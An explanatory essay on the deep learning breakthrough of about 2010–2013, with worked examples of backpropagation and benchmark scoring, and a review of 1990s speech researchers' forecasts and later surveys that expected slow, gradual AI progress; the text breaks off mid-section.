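# The deep learning breakthrough of around 2013 and the earlier expectation of gradual progress in AI

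## What is deep learning, and what happened around 2013?

Deep learning is a way of building computer programs that learn from examples. The program is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. "Deep" means that the network has many layers. Between about 2011 and 2014, such networks overtook the established methods of speech and image recognition, and researchers soon applied them to language processing, robotics and medical imaging. Few people in artificial intelligence (AI) expected this. In the early 1990s, researchers expected slow, steady progress over decades, and most still did in 2012.

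Deep learning was decades old by 2013. Frank Rosenblatt developed a simple trainable unit, the perceptron, in the 1950s and 1960s, and during the 1970s and 1980s several groups independently discovered how to train networks with more than one layer. By the late 1990s most of the machine-learning community had abandoned neural networks, as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) recall in a *Nature* review. Those three had kept working on them, and they later shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for that work.

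### A network that reads digits

Most people can read handwritten digits easily, but writing a program to do it is surprisingly hard. A 9 has a loop at the top and a vertical stroke at the bottom right, but exact rules based on that description have to allow for loops that don't close and strokes that lean. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, the opening chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, describes a small three-layer network for the task. The first layer holds a 28-by-28-pixel image as 784 numbers, each between 0 for white and 1 for black. The second layer has 15 units, and the third has ten, one for each digit. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, which makes 784 × 15 + 15 × 10 = 11,910 weights.

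Each unit after the first layer does the same calculation. It multiplies every incoming number by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, adds its own constant (the bias), and converts the total z to a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The last layer produces ten numbers, one for each digit, and the digit with the highest number is the network's answer. Whether the network recognizes a 9 correctly depends entirely on the weights and biases, which start out random.

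Training improves them. The programmer feeds in a picture of a known digit and compares the ten outputs with the ideal ones, which are 1 for the right digit and 0 for the other nine. Over a set of n training pictures, the error is

C = (1/2n) × Σ ‖y − a‖²

where y stands for the ideal outputs, a for the actual ones, and the sum runs over all the pictures. It might seem more natural to count the misread digits. But that count usually stays the same when a weight changes by a tiny amount, so it gives no clue about which way to move the weight. The squared error responds smoothly to such changes. The program can therefore work out, for each weight, which direction lowers the error, and take a small step that way. Then it does this again, many thousands of times.

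The weights in the middle of the network are the difficult ones, because they affect the error only through everything that comes after them. Backpropagation deals with this by starting at the output and working back. Suppose the picture shows a 9, and the network outputs 0.6 for "8", 0.3 for "9" and nearly 0 for everything else. The "8" unit is too high by 0.6 and the "9" unit is too low by 0.7. Multiplying each difference by the slope of the squashing function at that point, which is output × (1 − output), gives 0.144 for the "8" unit and −0.147 for the "9" unit. These numbers measure how fast the error changes as each unit's total input rises.

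Suppose a unit in the middle layer connects to "8" with a weight of 2 and to "9" with a weight of −1. The error changes with this unit's output at a rate of 2 × 0.144 + (−1) × (−0.147) = 0.435. The rate is positive, so the error grows when the unit's output grows, and the procedure adjusts the weights leading into the unit to lower its output for pictures like this one. In a network with more layers, the procedure repeats this calculation one layer at a time back to the pixels, applying the chain rule from school calculus at each layer.

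The textbook's network trains on 60,000 digits handwritten by 250 people. The test uses 10,000 digits from 250 different people, because a network that had merely memorised its training pictures could get all of those right but would fail on anyone else's writing. The program is 74 lines long and gets over 96 percent of the test digits right.

This network has a single layer between input and output, so it isn't considered deep. The famous networks of the 2010s used much the same parts in far greater numbers. AlexNet, which won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, had eight layers and 60 million weights, according to *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* in the newsletter Understanding AI. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small learned filters across the whole picture.

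### Features made by hand

For decades before deep learning, an engineer who knew the field usually built a recogniser by designing a set of measurements, or features, to extract from the raw image or sound. A fairly simple classifier then learned from those features. For digits, they might be the number of closed loops, the slant of the strokes and the ratio of height to width. A linear classifier, a common choice, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. These older systems also learned from examples, but they learned only this last step, and a person had to design everything before it.

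That human effort addressed a real problem, which LeCun and colleagues illustrate with the Samoyed, a white dog that looks rather like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may have very little in common pixel by pixel, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same background may be nearly identical. A simple classifier working on raw pixels can't group the first pair and separate the second. It needs features that pick up the small differences between dog and wolf while ignoring pose, lighting and background, and inventing these took skill. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the winners of the first contest on the ImageNet picture collection did it in 2010. They started from published features such as SIFT, a 2004 method that describes small patches of a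 picture by the directions of the edges in them. They then re-encoded these features and trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, on the result.

A deep network learns the features along with the classifier, so nobody designs the features. When researchers train one on photographs, the first layer typically ends up responding to edges at particular angles, the second to arrangements of edges, and later layers to parts of objects and then to whole objects.

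This difference affects how fast a change can spread. An edge feature designed for photographs is no use for recognising speech, so each field had its own specialists and its own slowly improving tools. Backpropagation works the same way on pixels, sound or text. LeCun and colleagues also point out that a method with so little hand engineering can easily take advantage of more data and computing power, since nobody has to redesign the features first.

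### Benchmarks and how they count errors

A benchmark is a shared test set with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems from year to year. The best known is the ImageNet contest, which ran annually from 2010. Its organisers published labelled training pictures, withheld the labels of the test pictures, and scored the entries on their own server. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of AI tests, likens this format to a closed-book exam. From 2012 to 2014, the contest used 1,000 categories, 1.3 million training pictures and 100,000 test pictures, according to *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014).

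The contest's main score was the top-5 error. A system named five categories for each picture, and it made an error only if the correct label was not among them. The organisers allowed five guesses because, with over a million pictures, they could label only one object in each. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a system that named the apple would not really be wrong.

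Suppose a system labels five test pictures. Its first guess is right for three of them, its third guess is right for the fourth, and all five of its guesses are wrong for the fifth. Its top-5 error is 1 in 5, or 20 percent. Its top-1 error, which counts only the first guess, is 2 in 5, or 40 percent. Naming five categories at random would give a top-5 error of 99.5 percent. Russakovsky and colleagues found that both measures ranked the contest entries in the same order, and from 2012 the contest used only top-5 error.

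Speech recognition uses the word error rate. It compares the recogniser's text with a correct transcript and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other:

word error rate = 100 × (wrong words + added words + missing words) / words in the correct transcript

The textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* gives an example from a real telephone call. The speaker ended a sentence with "I left the portable phone upstairs last night", and the recogniser returned "I love to portable form of stores last night". Four words are wrong and one is extra, so there are five errors for eight spoken words, a rate of 62.5 percent. The whole sentence, which had a messier beginning, has ten errors for 13 words, or 76.9 percent. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100 percent. The measure also ignores meaning, so losing "Tuesday" counts the same as losing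 "the".

Speech researchers often report relative improvements, which can mislead newcomers because they sound larger than absolute ones. If the word error rate falls from 30 to 20 percent, the absolute drop is 10 percentage points and the relative reduction is one third.

Benchmarks also helped methods spread. Speech laboratories in programmes funded by the US defence research agency met in roughly annual "bakeoffs". Everyone could see which ideas had reduced errors the year before, so everyone copied them.

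### The years 2009 to 2014

Most of the people who have written this history took part in it. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) look back on work that they and their students did. Microsoft's research arm published accounts of its own speech work. Chang's *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward* (2011) covers the research, and Knies's *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts* covers the first product. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) presents the shared view of four speech groups that had adopted the method. The enthusiasm in these accounts deserves some discounting, but the order of events is clear enough.

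| When | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Two graduate students get deep networks level with the best systems on a small speech benchmark | *Deep Learning for AI* |
| 2009 | Fei-Fei Li's group publishes the ImageNet picture collection | Understanding AI |
| 2010 | The first ImageNet contest takes place, and hand-designed features win | Russakovsky and colleagues |
| 2010 | Microsoft researchers beat the standard speech method on spoken web searches | Chang |
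| August 2011 | Microsoft presents a larger gain on recorded telephone calls | Chang |
| Within a year of that | Microsoft puts deep networks into a service that indexes audio and video | Knies |
| 2012 | Google uses them for voice search on Android phones | *Deep Learning for AI* |
| 2012 | Four speech research groups publish a joint paper on the method | Hinton and colleagues |
| October 2012 | Alex Krizhevsky presents AlexNet to computer-vision researchers in Florence | Understanding AI |
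| Within months of that | Google buys the company that Geoffrey Hinton had formed with his students | Understanding AI |
| 2013 | The vast majority of ImageNet entries use deep convolutional networks | Russakovsky and colleagues |
| 2014 | Almost all ImageNet teams use them, and the number of teams rises from 24 to 36 | Russakovsky and colleagues |

The 2009 entry is the least certain. According to *Deep Learning for AI*, the students' networks slightly outperformed the best existing systems, but according to *Automatic Speech Recognition*, they only came close. There is no such disagreement about 2012. Deep learning's spread beyond speech and pictures is harder to date precisely, but it was well under way by May 2015, when LeCun and colleagues listed successes in predicting the activity of drug molecules, analysing particle-accelerator data and reconstructing brain circuits, along with promising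 results in translation.

Nothing decisive happened in 2013 itself, and people who were there choose other dates. Microsoft's Li Deng puts the first significant impact on speech recognition in 2010 (*From Speech Recognition to Language and Multimodal Processing*, 2016), as does a colleague, Seide (*Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, 2013). Russakovsky and colleagues, who ran the image contest, see the turning point in 2012. Bengio, in Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* (2016), goes back to 2005, when a small group with Canadian funding began to make headway on training deeper networks. *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, an essay from 2021, dates the resurgence of neural networks from about 2008, when computers became fast enough, and the decade of remarkable progress from around 2011.

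The year 2013 is a convenient date for the breakthrough because deep learning had by then become normal practice in image and speech recognition. A deep network was a novelty in the 2012 ImageNet contest, but nearly everyone submitted one in 2013. Speech researchers had also settled on a recipe by 2013, which consisted mostly of plenty of data and enough layers. The discoveries came earlier, in 2009–2012 for speech and in the autumn of 2012 for images. Other fields and large companies adopted deep learning over the next year or so.

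The remaining questions are why so many well-informed researchers expected slow progress, and why that expectation failed in several fields within about four years.

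## What did researchers expect in the early 1990s, and had that changed by 2012?

Speech researchers left the best written record of what people in AI expected before deep learning. In 1993 the US National Academy of Sciences held a colloquium on voice communication between people and machines, and the papers came out as a book in 1994. Several contributors put dates on their predictions. Starting in 1997, speech researchers also answered a questionnaire every six years about the future of their field. In both records, researchers expected useful but narrow products within a few years and thought anything like human ability was decades away, and by 2009 they were, if anything, more pessimistic.

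### Forecasts from the 1993 colloquium

In 1993, AT&T was using a commercially successful speech recogniser that needed to recognise only five words to automate some of the work of its telephone operators. Callers named the kind of call they wanted, such as "collect", or said "operator" to reach a person, and the system could pick out the key word even from a longer sentence. Wilpon (1994), who worked at AT&T, described the system in *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications* and gave an estimate that it would soon handle over a billion calls a year. He also wrote that no machine could transcribe natural speech as well as a trained stenographer, and that this goal was not yet in sight.

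The field had a history of low ambitions. In an influential 1969 article, John Pierce argued that speech recognition was futile because a machine would need a person's knowledge of language and everyday life. In 1980 George Doddington replied that nobody needed the ultimate machine to get simple information over the telephone. Wilpon thought both were right, because Pierce's ideal recogniser still did not exist but tens of thousands of limited ones were in use.

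Wilpon's own predictions follow this division. He expected engineers to overcome several practical problems, such as background noise and differences between telephones, within two to five years. He expected recognisers to handle large vocabularies and any speaker accurately before 2000, but only in highly structured applications. He also predicted that by 2000 more people would get information from remote computers by talking than by pressing telephone keys. But he expected computers to remain far worse than people at understanding speech "until well into the next century". He thought mass-market telephone services that depended on understanding unrestricted speech were several decades away, and that conversation as fluent as that between two people might take another generation or two.

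He allowed that progress might be faster. "It is impossible to predict when a technical revolution will occur," he wrote, and he pointed out that few people in the 1960s could have foreseen what large-scale integrated circuits would do to society. He thought people could say with assurance only that existing methods would go somewhat further. His dates therefore cover what engineers could build on the science of 1993 and leave out any revolution, because he couldn't date one. His final prediction was that at least one of the other six would turn out wrong.

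Wilpon also repeated an old observation that technology forecasts tend to be too optimistic in the short term and too pessimistic in the long term. He said he had tried to counteract this by carefully pointing out the limits of current technology. That is a reasonable way to correct short-term optimism, but it does not correct long-term pessimism and may well make it worse.

Furui (1994), in *Toward the Ultimate Synthesis/Recognition System*, came closest to drawing gradual progress as a line. A table in the paper projects what commercial recognisers would be able to do:

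| Year | Words the system knows | Kind of speech | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 10–30 | Separate or connected words | Voice dialling, catalogue orders |
| 1995 | 100–1,000 | Continuous speech | Processing transactions, controlling robots |
| 2000 | 5,000–20,000 | Continuous speech on a set task | Dictation, access to databases |
| After 2000 | Unrestricted | Spontaneous speech | Conversation, telephone translation |

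Each row before the last is a bigger version of the row above it. The last row has no end date, and Furui thought its systems would probably depend on automatic learning. That was a good guess, although the paper does not single out neural networks as the method.

Flanagan (1994), in *Speech Communication*, expected that by 2000 machines would hold conversations using 100,000 words, five times Furui's upper figure, provided that the conversation kept to a particular task. Recognising any speaker on any subject would still be "on the far horizon". But he also expected a single chip to go from about 50 million calculations a second to about a billion by 2000. If researchers could invent algorithms to use this computing power, he wrote, 2001 might bring a machine like HAL, the talking computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

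The HAL remark is hard to reconcile with the distant time horizon, and it may have been partly a joke. Still, it is the only place in these forecasts where faster chips make a sudden advance possible. *Voice Communication Between Humans and Machines* (1990), a Bell Labs abstract from three years earlier, predicts fluent conversation on limited topics within the decade but states, without allowing for such an advance, that a computer able to talk to anyone about anything will not exist by 2001.

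Flanagan was unusual in checking his own record. He had found slides from 1980 with his forecasts for the next five and ten years, and was surprised that about half of the forecasts were accurate. But he had completely missed CELP, a new method of compressing speech, even though he had been in close contact with the research that led to it.

### "Evolutionary" by choice

The colloquium's last session was on technology in the year 2001. Its chairman, Frank Fallside, said in his opening remarks that the organisers had first called it "Future Technology" and wanted free speculation, but the speakers settled on "evolutionary" rather than "revolutionary" technology, meaning what was likely to be possible by 2001. Their forecasts are therefore weaker evidence of what they privately expected, since speakers who had agreed to leave out revolutions would naturally predict gradual progress.

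Fallside died shortly after the colloquium. The account of the session in *Speech Technology in the Year 2001* (Levinson and Fallside, 1994) combines a transcript of his remarks with Levinson's commentary. According to Levinson, none of the three speakers dated any prediction, although Furui's printed table contains dates. Bishnu Atal's talk listed unsolved problems, including learning, adaptation, meaning and the quality of synthetic voices. Atal took these as signs of gaps in the scientific understanding of speech, and suggested that new mathematical descriptions of the sound signal might help with some of these problems.

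Not everyone agreed on how serious the gaps were. In an earlier session, people had said that nothing fundamental stood in the way of applying speech technology. Levinson thought the calls for basic research in the last session directly contradicted this. He believed that the technology for really advanced applications did not exist, and that the science of speech was too incomplete to support it.

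Levinson wrote that everyone else was trying to work out how spoken language works, capture it in a mathematical model and then program the model. He and Fallside wanted instead to build a machine with feedback, surround it with language and let it adapt, so that its designers would need only a limited understanding of language beforehand. Fallside's machine would learn listening and speaking together, as children do. Levinson's would be a robot with senses that explored a natural environment with a cooperative teacher.

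The deep networks of 2010–2012 learned from recordings with transcripts, so they were very different from this robot. But both used the idea of letting a machine learn what its designers can't explain. In 1994 that idea's own supporters called it unconventional, highly speculative and not feasible for the time being.

Levinson believed that a machine indistinguishable from a person in natural conversation was possible, but thought that the people at the colloquium would most likely not live to see one. He ended by hoping that whoever finally solved the problem would not wonder why his generation had been "so conservative in our thinking".

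### Language, vision and robotics

Researchers on written language sounded more hopeful, at least about the near future. In their *White Paper on Natural Language Processing* (1989), Weischedel, Carbonell and colleagues predicted several scientific breakthroughs within three to ten years. Programs would make sense of vague and faulty sentences, keep track of a speaker's intentions, and learn large parts of grammar and vocabulary automatically. They expected much narrower products over the next decade, including systems that read messages on a restricted subject and updated a database, and others that wrote up the contents of a database as text.

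Long-term expectations for language were no higher than for speech. They wrote that a computer's skill with language "may never be as great as a human's". They mentioned neural networks in passing, as a kind of parallel computing that researchers might work on more in the next decade.

The white paper also reproduces a consultant's market forecast. It put US sales of "talkwriters", machines that would type what a person said, at $5.7 million in 1987 and predicted $306 million by 1995. Weischedel and colleagues were writing for a committee and ended by recommending more money for their field, which probably explains some of the confidence. Researchers asking for funding have good reason to promise breakthroughs within the lifetime of a grant, but much less reason to make firm predictions about the decades after it.

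Five years later, Marcus (1994), in *New Trends in Natural Language Processing*, concluded that hand-written grammars were unlikely to cope with unrestricted text in the near term. Until about 1990, researchers had written all the grammar rules in these systems by hand. In an informal test that year, some of the best American parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, analysed sentences of no more than 13 words from news reports. Most of the parsers got more than 60 percent of the sentences wrong. The developer of another well-known parser tried the same test in 1992, and that parser got 70 percent wrong.

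But he also reported surprising progress in labelling words by part of speech. Many English words can be several parts of speech, as in "Can we can the can?", where "can" is an auxiliary verb, then a main verb, then a noun. Around 1984, most language researchers thought it completely intractable for a program to tell these apart. By 1994, several programs labelled 95 to 97.5 percent of words correctly. Most did this by counting, in a large body of labelled text, how often each word served as each part of speech and how often each part of speech followed another.

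An earlier success of the same kind came in 1985, when Kenneth Church wrote a program that guessed which language a surname came from so that a speech synthesiser could pronounce it properly. For each language, the program simply multiplied the probabilities of all the three-letter sequences in the name, and it then picked the language with the highest result. Such a program can use clues like the "ghe" in "Aldrighetti". Church's program worked well, but many language researchers dismissed it as a fluke. They had assumed that such problems required something close to human understanding.

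By 1994, in at least one field, simple statistical methods with plenty of examples had outperformed careful expert rules. Marcus expected similar improvements in the coming years to come from combining statistics more and more deeply with linguistic knowledge. He did not predict that learning from examples would one day replace most of that knowledge, and he gave no date for machines that understand ordinary text.

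There seem to be no comparable dated forecasts from computer vision or robotics in these years. In 1991 Ramesh Jain and Thomas Binford opened a debate in the journal *CVGIP: Image Understanding* about how computer vision researchers should work, not when they would succeed. The 1994 report on intelligent systems that the American Association for Artificial Intelligence wrote for ARPA, the US defence research agency, was a research proposal, not a forecast. A few outsiders to the consensus, notably the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, did publish dates for machines with human abilities.

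The evidence that AI researchers in the early 1990s expected slow, steady progress therefore comes mainly from speech research, with some from language research. Researchers in vision and robotics probably expected the same, but nobody can check this in the same way.

### Five surveys of speech researchers

Roger Moore, a speech researcher at the University of Sheffield, started the surveys in 1997 at a workshop on automatic speech recognition and understanding that leading researchers attended every two years. He gave each of them a sheet with 12 statements and asked for the year each statement would become true, or an "X" for never. The statements ranged from the mundane (most new PCs come with dictation software) to the distant (people can chat to a machine by telephone for ten minutes without realising it is a machine). At least one was a joke, about people losing their voices from talking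 to computers all day and buying keyboards instead.

The answers in 1997 were very negative, even though Dragon NaturallySpeaking, the first commercial program for dictating continuous speech, had come out that April and IBM had released a rival in June. The researchers at the workshop worried about how funding agencies would react to such negative results, so they agreed not to publish them. Moore (2005) first published them in the open literature, in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*, alongside the results of the second survey.

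Researchers' published forecasts were probably somewhat more optimistic than their private beliefs, which matters when reading any public forecast by researchers who depend on grants. The 1989 white paper promised a committee breakthroughs and asked it for money. Eight years later, speech researchers surveyed one another, found the result discouraging and kept it private.

Moore repeated the 12 statements every six years, later with Ricard Marxer, and added new ones along the way. Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, give the results of all five surveys:

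| | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 81 | 105 | 127 | 61 | 21 |
| Median year, first 12 statements | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |
| Years away | 13 | 17 | 19 | 10 | 9 |
| Answers of "never" | 17% | 22% | 28% | 17% | 2% |
| **Machines transcribe speech as accurately as the average human transcriber** | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Answers of "never" | 9% | 19% | 19% | 4% | 0% |
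| **Most recognisers have completely abandoned hidden Markov models** | – | 2040 | 2033 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Answers of "never" | – | 41% | 29% | 9% | 0% |

The first three columns show that the predicted dates generally got later with each survey. In the 12 years between 1997 and 2009, the median date became 18 years later, and the date for matching a human transcriber became 15 years later. The median answer for the ten-minute telephone chat was 2050 in all three surveys, which looks more like a round number meaning "not soon" than a calculation. One person in 1997 answered "in 10 years" to every statement, adding that this answer had been valid for 25 years and would stay valid for the next 25.

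The median, or middle, answer moved back by ten years between the two surveys. The 2005 paper reports a mean of 2056 for the first survey and 2055 for the second, from which Moore concluded that researchers had become neither more optimistic nor more pessimistic. But a few people had answered with years such as 5001 and 10000, which affect the mean much more than the median.

Many of the "never" answers came from the keyboard joke and from the statement "No more need for speech research", which speech researchers understandably rejected. In 2009 these two accounted for about half of the "never" answers. Without them, the figures are lower but the pattern is the same. For the other ten statements, the average share of "never" answers was about 8 percent in 1997, 13 percent in 2003, 17 percent in 2009 and 8 percent again in 2015.

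Some statements also measure demand more than technology. The median date for booking airline tickets by voice went from 2007 in the first survey to 2032 in the fourth, when 41 percent said it would never be normal. In Moore and Marxer's (2016) paper on the first four surveys, respondents explain that websites had become a better way to book a flight. The later date is therefore weak evidence about how well computers could recognise speech. The transcription statement is only about accuracy, and its date also moved later.

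In 2009 there was no correlation between how long people had worked in the field and how optimistic they were. That counts against the idea that disappointed older researchers were lowering the result, or that newcomers saw something they had missed.

The statement about hidden Markov models is the closest to a question about a breakthrough, because respondents had to predict when researchers would drop their main tool. These statistical models of sound sequences had been the basis of speech recognition since the 1980s. In 2003, the median researcher expected most systems to use them until 2040, and 41 percent thought they always would. Moore and Marxer write that almost half of respondents thought this up to 2009, but their table gives 29 percent for that year. Opinion was already shifting a little before deep networks had achieved much. Even so, the earliest date anyone gave in 2009 for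 dropping the models was 2013.

That answer was reasonable if taken literally. From 2010, Microsoft and others introduced deep networks to do part of the recogniser's job but kept the hidden Markov model around them. The surveys up to 2009 could not show whether researchers expected this, because none of their 26 statements mentioned neural networks. In 2015 Moore and Marxer added a statement that deep networks would replace all the major components of speech systems, and the median answer for when this would happen was 2022.

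The largest change in the series came between 2009 and 2015, when the median distance fell from 19 years to 10. For the first time, some statements received no "never" answers, including those about automatic transcription of courts and parliaments and telephones that translate between languages. Moore and Marxer hypothesized that Apple's voice assistant Siri, launched in 2011, and the growing impact of deep learning had raised researchers' confidence, but the survey can't separate these two possible causes.

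The 2021 results need more caution. Only 21 people answered, although many attended the online workshop, so a handful of different respondents could have changed the results. Moore and Marxer describe a dramatic increase in optimism, and the answer "never" did almost disappear. But the median number of years until the predicted date fell only from 10 to 9, and the median date itself moved later, from 2025 to 2030.

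Moore asked survey respondents when things would happen, not how, so even a larger sample would not show whether they expected gradual progress. Someone who answered 2035 for human-level transcription might have imagined a small gain every year until then, or decades of stagnation followed by a discovery. The colloquium papers are more informative on this point because Furui, Wilpon and Flanagan all described the steps they expected. The surveys do show that slow expectations were not confined to the few people the Academy had invited to speak, and that 16 years of faster computers and commercial products had not shortened the time respondents expected progress to take.

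### Still far away in 2010–2012

In his essay *Rest in Peas* (2010), Robert Fortner went further than the surveyed researchers. He argued that the accuracy of speech recognisers had stopped improving in about 2001, well short of human level, and that the field had in effect died without anyone acknowledging it. That same year, Microsoft researchers used a deep network to beat the standard method at recognising spoken web searches.

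Expectations for AI as a whole were no higher. A panel convened by the field's main American society in 2008–2009 was sceptical of talk of an "intelligence explosion". In 2012 the economist and former AI researcher Robin Hanson began asking experienced people in the field how far their own subfield had come in the past 20 years, as a percentage of the distance to human-level ability, and whether progress had sped up. Most answered 5 to 10 percent, and almost none had noticed any acceleration.

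Hanson extended this rate into the future. If a field covers p percent of the distance in 20 years and keeps to the same speed, the time left is

years remaining = 20 × (100 − p) / p

This gives 180 years for 10 percent and 380 years for 5 percent. So by Hanson's reasoning, human-level AI was probably centuries away unless the rate of progress changed.

This is a weak survey, because Hanson asked a small number of people he happened to meet, who were not a representative sample of the field. The percentages are also very imprecise. Nobody knows what 5 percent of the way to human vision or human language would look like, and the formula is most sensitive in the range of the answers he received. Answering 4 percent instead of 5 adds a century to the forecast. The calculation also assumes a constant rate of progress, which is the point in dispute. The survey is still useful as a record of how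 slow progress felt to people who had spent 20 years on it. It also shows how much the forecasts of the time could vary with the question. The speech researchers of 2009 put human-level transcription 26 years away, but that was a single task, whereas Hanson asked about everything a subfield was trying to achieve.

In October 2012 Andrej Karpathy, then a Stanford doctoral student in computer vision, published a blog post called *The state of Computer Vision and AI: we are really, really far away*. It discusses a photograph of a man weighing himself while Barack Obama, behind him, secretly presses a foot on the scale and the people around them laugh. To get the joke, a viewer has to know how scales work, what the man can't see, and what he will think when he reads the number. Karpathy saw no clear path to a program that could do this.

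Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in Florence that month. AlexNet could label the objects in a photograph far better than earlier programs, but it could not have explained why the people in the photograph were laughing.

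## Why did gradual progress seem the reasonable expectation?

In the early 1990s, researchers who expected slow progress had mostly good reasons. AI had a long record of failed promises, and its measurable improvements had come from many small steps. Neural networks had already disappointed people twice, and machines were still very bad at things small children do easily.

### Forty years of failed promises

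In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated about 60 Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six rules of grammar. One of the project's leaders expected practical machine translation within about five years. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. The government then stopped most of its funding for the research. John Pierce, the committee's chairman, attacked speech recognition research in 1969.

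Researchers call a general collapse of AI funding and interest an AI winter. The first came in the 1970s. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI had fallen far short of its aims, and Britain limited its support to a few universities. In the United States, ARPA greatly reduced its AI funding around the same time.

The second winter followed the boom in expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. Some worked. XCON, for example, chose the parts for each computer that customers ordered from Digital Equipment Corporation and saved the company millions of dollars a year. But people had to extract every rule from an expert and rewrite it when the products changed, and the programs failed easily on cases the rules didn't cover. The developers also invented ways of handling uncertainty that did not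 use probabilities, as Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues recall in their course slides, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in about 1987, and much of the funding disappeared too.

Neural networks had their own boom and collapse. Rosenblatt and the US Navy announced the perceptron at a press conference in 1958. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book of proofs about what simple perceptrons could not do. The best-known example is "exclusive or", where the perceptron should switch on only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. A simple perceptron switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs (1 for on, 0 for off) and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so t can't be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ are each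 greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, and the perceptron wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

A second layer solves this problem, but nobody then had a good way to train one. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the usual story is that Minsky and Papert's book ended the enthusiasm for perceptrons, including multilayer ones. Minsky thought so too. But Michael Arbib, a researcher quoted in Liu's *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks* (2024), says that funding and fashion had already moved to other methods. As early as 1961, someone at the Stanford Research Institute warned a job applicant, Nils Nilsson, that working on neural networks could damage his reputation.

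This history was a good reason to doubt anyone who promised a breakthrough in five years. It was weaker evidence about the next 20 or 30 years, because most of the failures involved hand-coded rules. The booms and collapses also fit poorly with steady progress, so they were better grounds for expecting no breakthrough soon than for expecting a small improvement every year.

### Steady gains in speech recognition

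The best reason to expect gradual progress was that it was already happening. Makhoul and Schwartz (1994) report in *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* that the word error rate fell by a factor of five in five years in the speech programme ARPA started in 1984. They attribute the improvement to better models of sounds and word sequences, shared data, and faster experiments.

The laboratories shared recordings for training and testing, including sentences read aloud from a 1,000-word naval vocabulary, and took a new test every six to nine months. Faster computers and search methods let a researcher run a large experiment overnight, change something in the morning and run it again.

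No single idea explains the fall. Makhoul and Schwartz give rough figures for how much several changes reduced errors:

| Change to the recogniser | Word errors fell by |
|---|---|
| A separate model of each sound for each pair of neighbouring sounds | About half |
| Measuring how the sound is changing, as well as the sound itself | About half |
| Allowing for the way words run into each other | About 20% |
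| Better estimates for sounds that are rare in the training data | About 20% |
| Adding a neural network | 10–20% |

The first change helps because the same vowel sounds different in "grey" and "whales" due to the consonants around it. With 40 basic sounds, there are 40³ = 64,000 possible combinations of a sound and its two neighbours, although only a few thousand may occur. If the first four gains multiplied, the remaining error would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16 of the original, a sixfold fall. Gains measured on different systems rarely multiply exactly, but this estimate is close to what the programme achieved.

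The neural networks in the last row assisted a hidden Markov model and did not replace it. They helped about as much as better estimates for rare sounds did. A researcher in 1993 could reasonably have concluded that neural networks were one more useful component.

More data also helped, but slowly. On the naval sentences, the error rate was inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of training data, so halving the errors took four times as much speech, and cutting them tenfold would have taken 100 times as much. Even this may overstate the benefit of more data, since the test sentences followed the same patterns as the training sentences. On newspaper text, doubling the data made no significant difference. Makhoul and Schwartz suggested that larger models might make better use of more data, but called this an open research question.

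A fivefold fall in five years means about 28 percent fewer errors each year. Both speakers in one session of the 1993 colloquium, and many people in the audience, thought the best systems made about ten times as many errors as people. At 28 percent a year, closing that gap would take about seven years. In Makhoul and Schwartz's summary, the fivefold fall took a decade, and at that rate closing the gap would take about 14 years. Anyone who extended the trend would have expected human-level accuracy between about 2000 and 2007, much sooner than most speech researchers later predicted.

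Levinson (1994), in *Speech Recognition Technology*, rejected this reasoning. He compared it to the work of ancient astronomers, who made an incorrect theory more accurate by adding circles to the orbits of the planets. He also cited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's warning that climbing a tree may look like progress towards the moon, but the progress stops at the top of the tree. Levinson wanted a revolution that would make meaning central to speech recognition. Yet he expected painfully slow improvement at first, with human-level recognition becoming common only in 40 to 50 years. That was much later than the dates given by people who didn't believe a revolution was coming.

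Levinson was right that small gains might stop well short of the goal, and the slower progress after 2001 fits this warning. He described the revolution less accurately, since the deep networks of 2010–2012 greatly improved transcription without making meaning central.

Progress in image recognition also looked gradual as late as 2011. A support vector machine won the ImageNet contest again that year and barely improved on the 2010 winner, according to Understanding AI. Fei-Fei Li began to wonder whether her picture collection was too difficult for existing algorithms.

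### Why deep networks would not train

Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, revived interest in neural networks. In principle, it could train a network with any number of layers, but networks with many layers usually learned badly. Researchers knew one important reason for this by the early 1990s.

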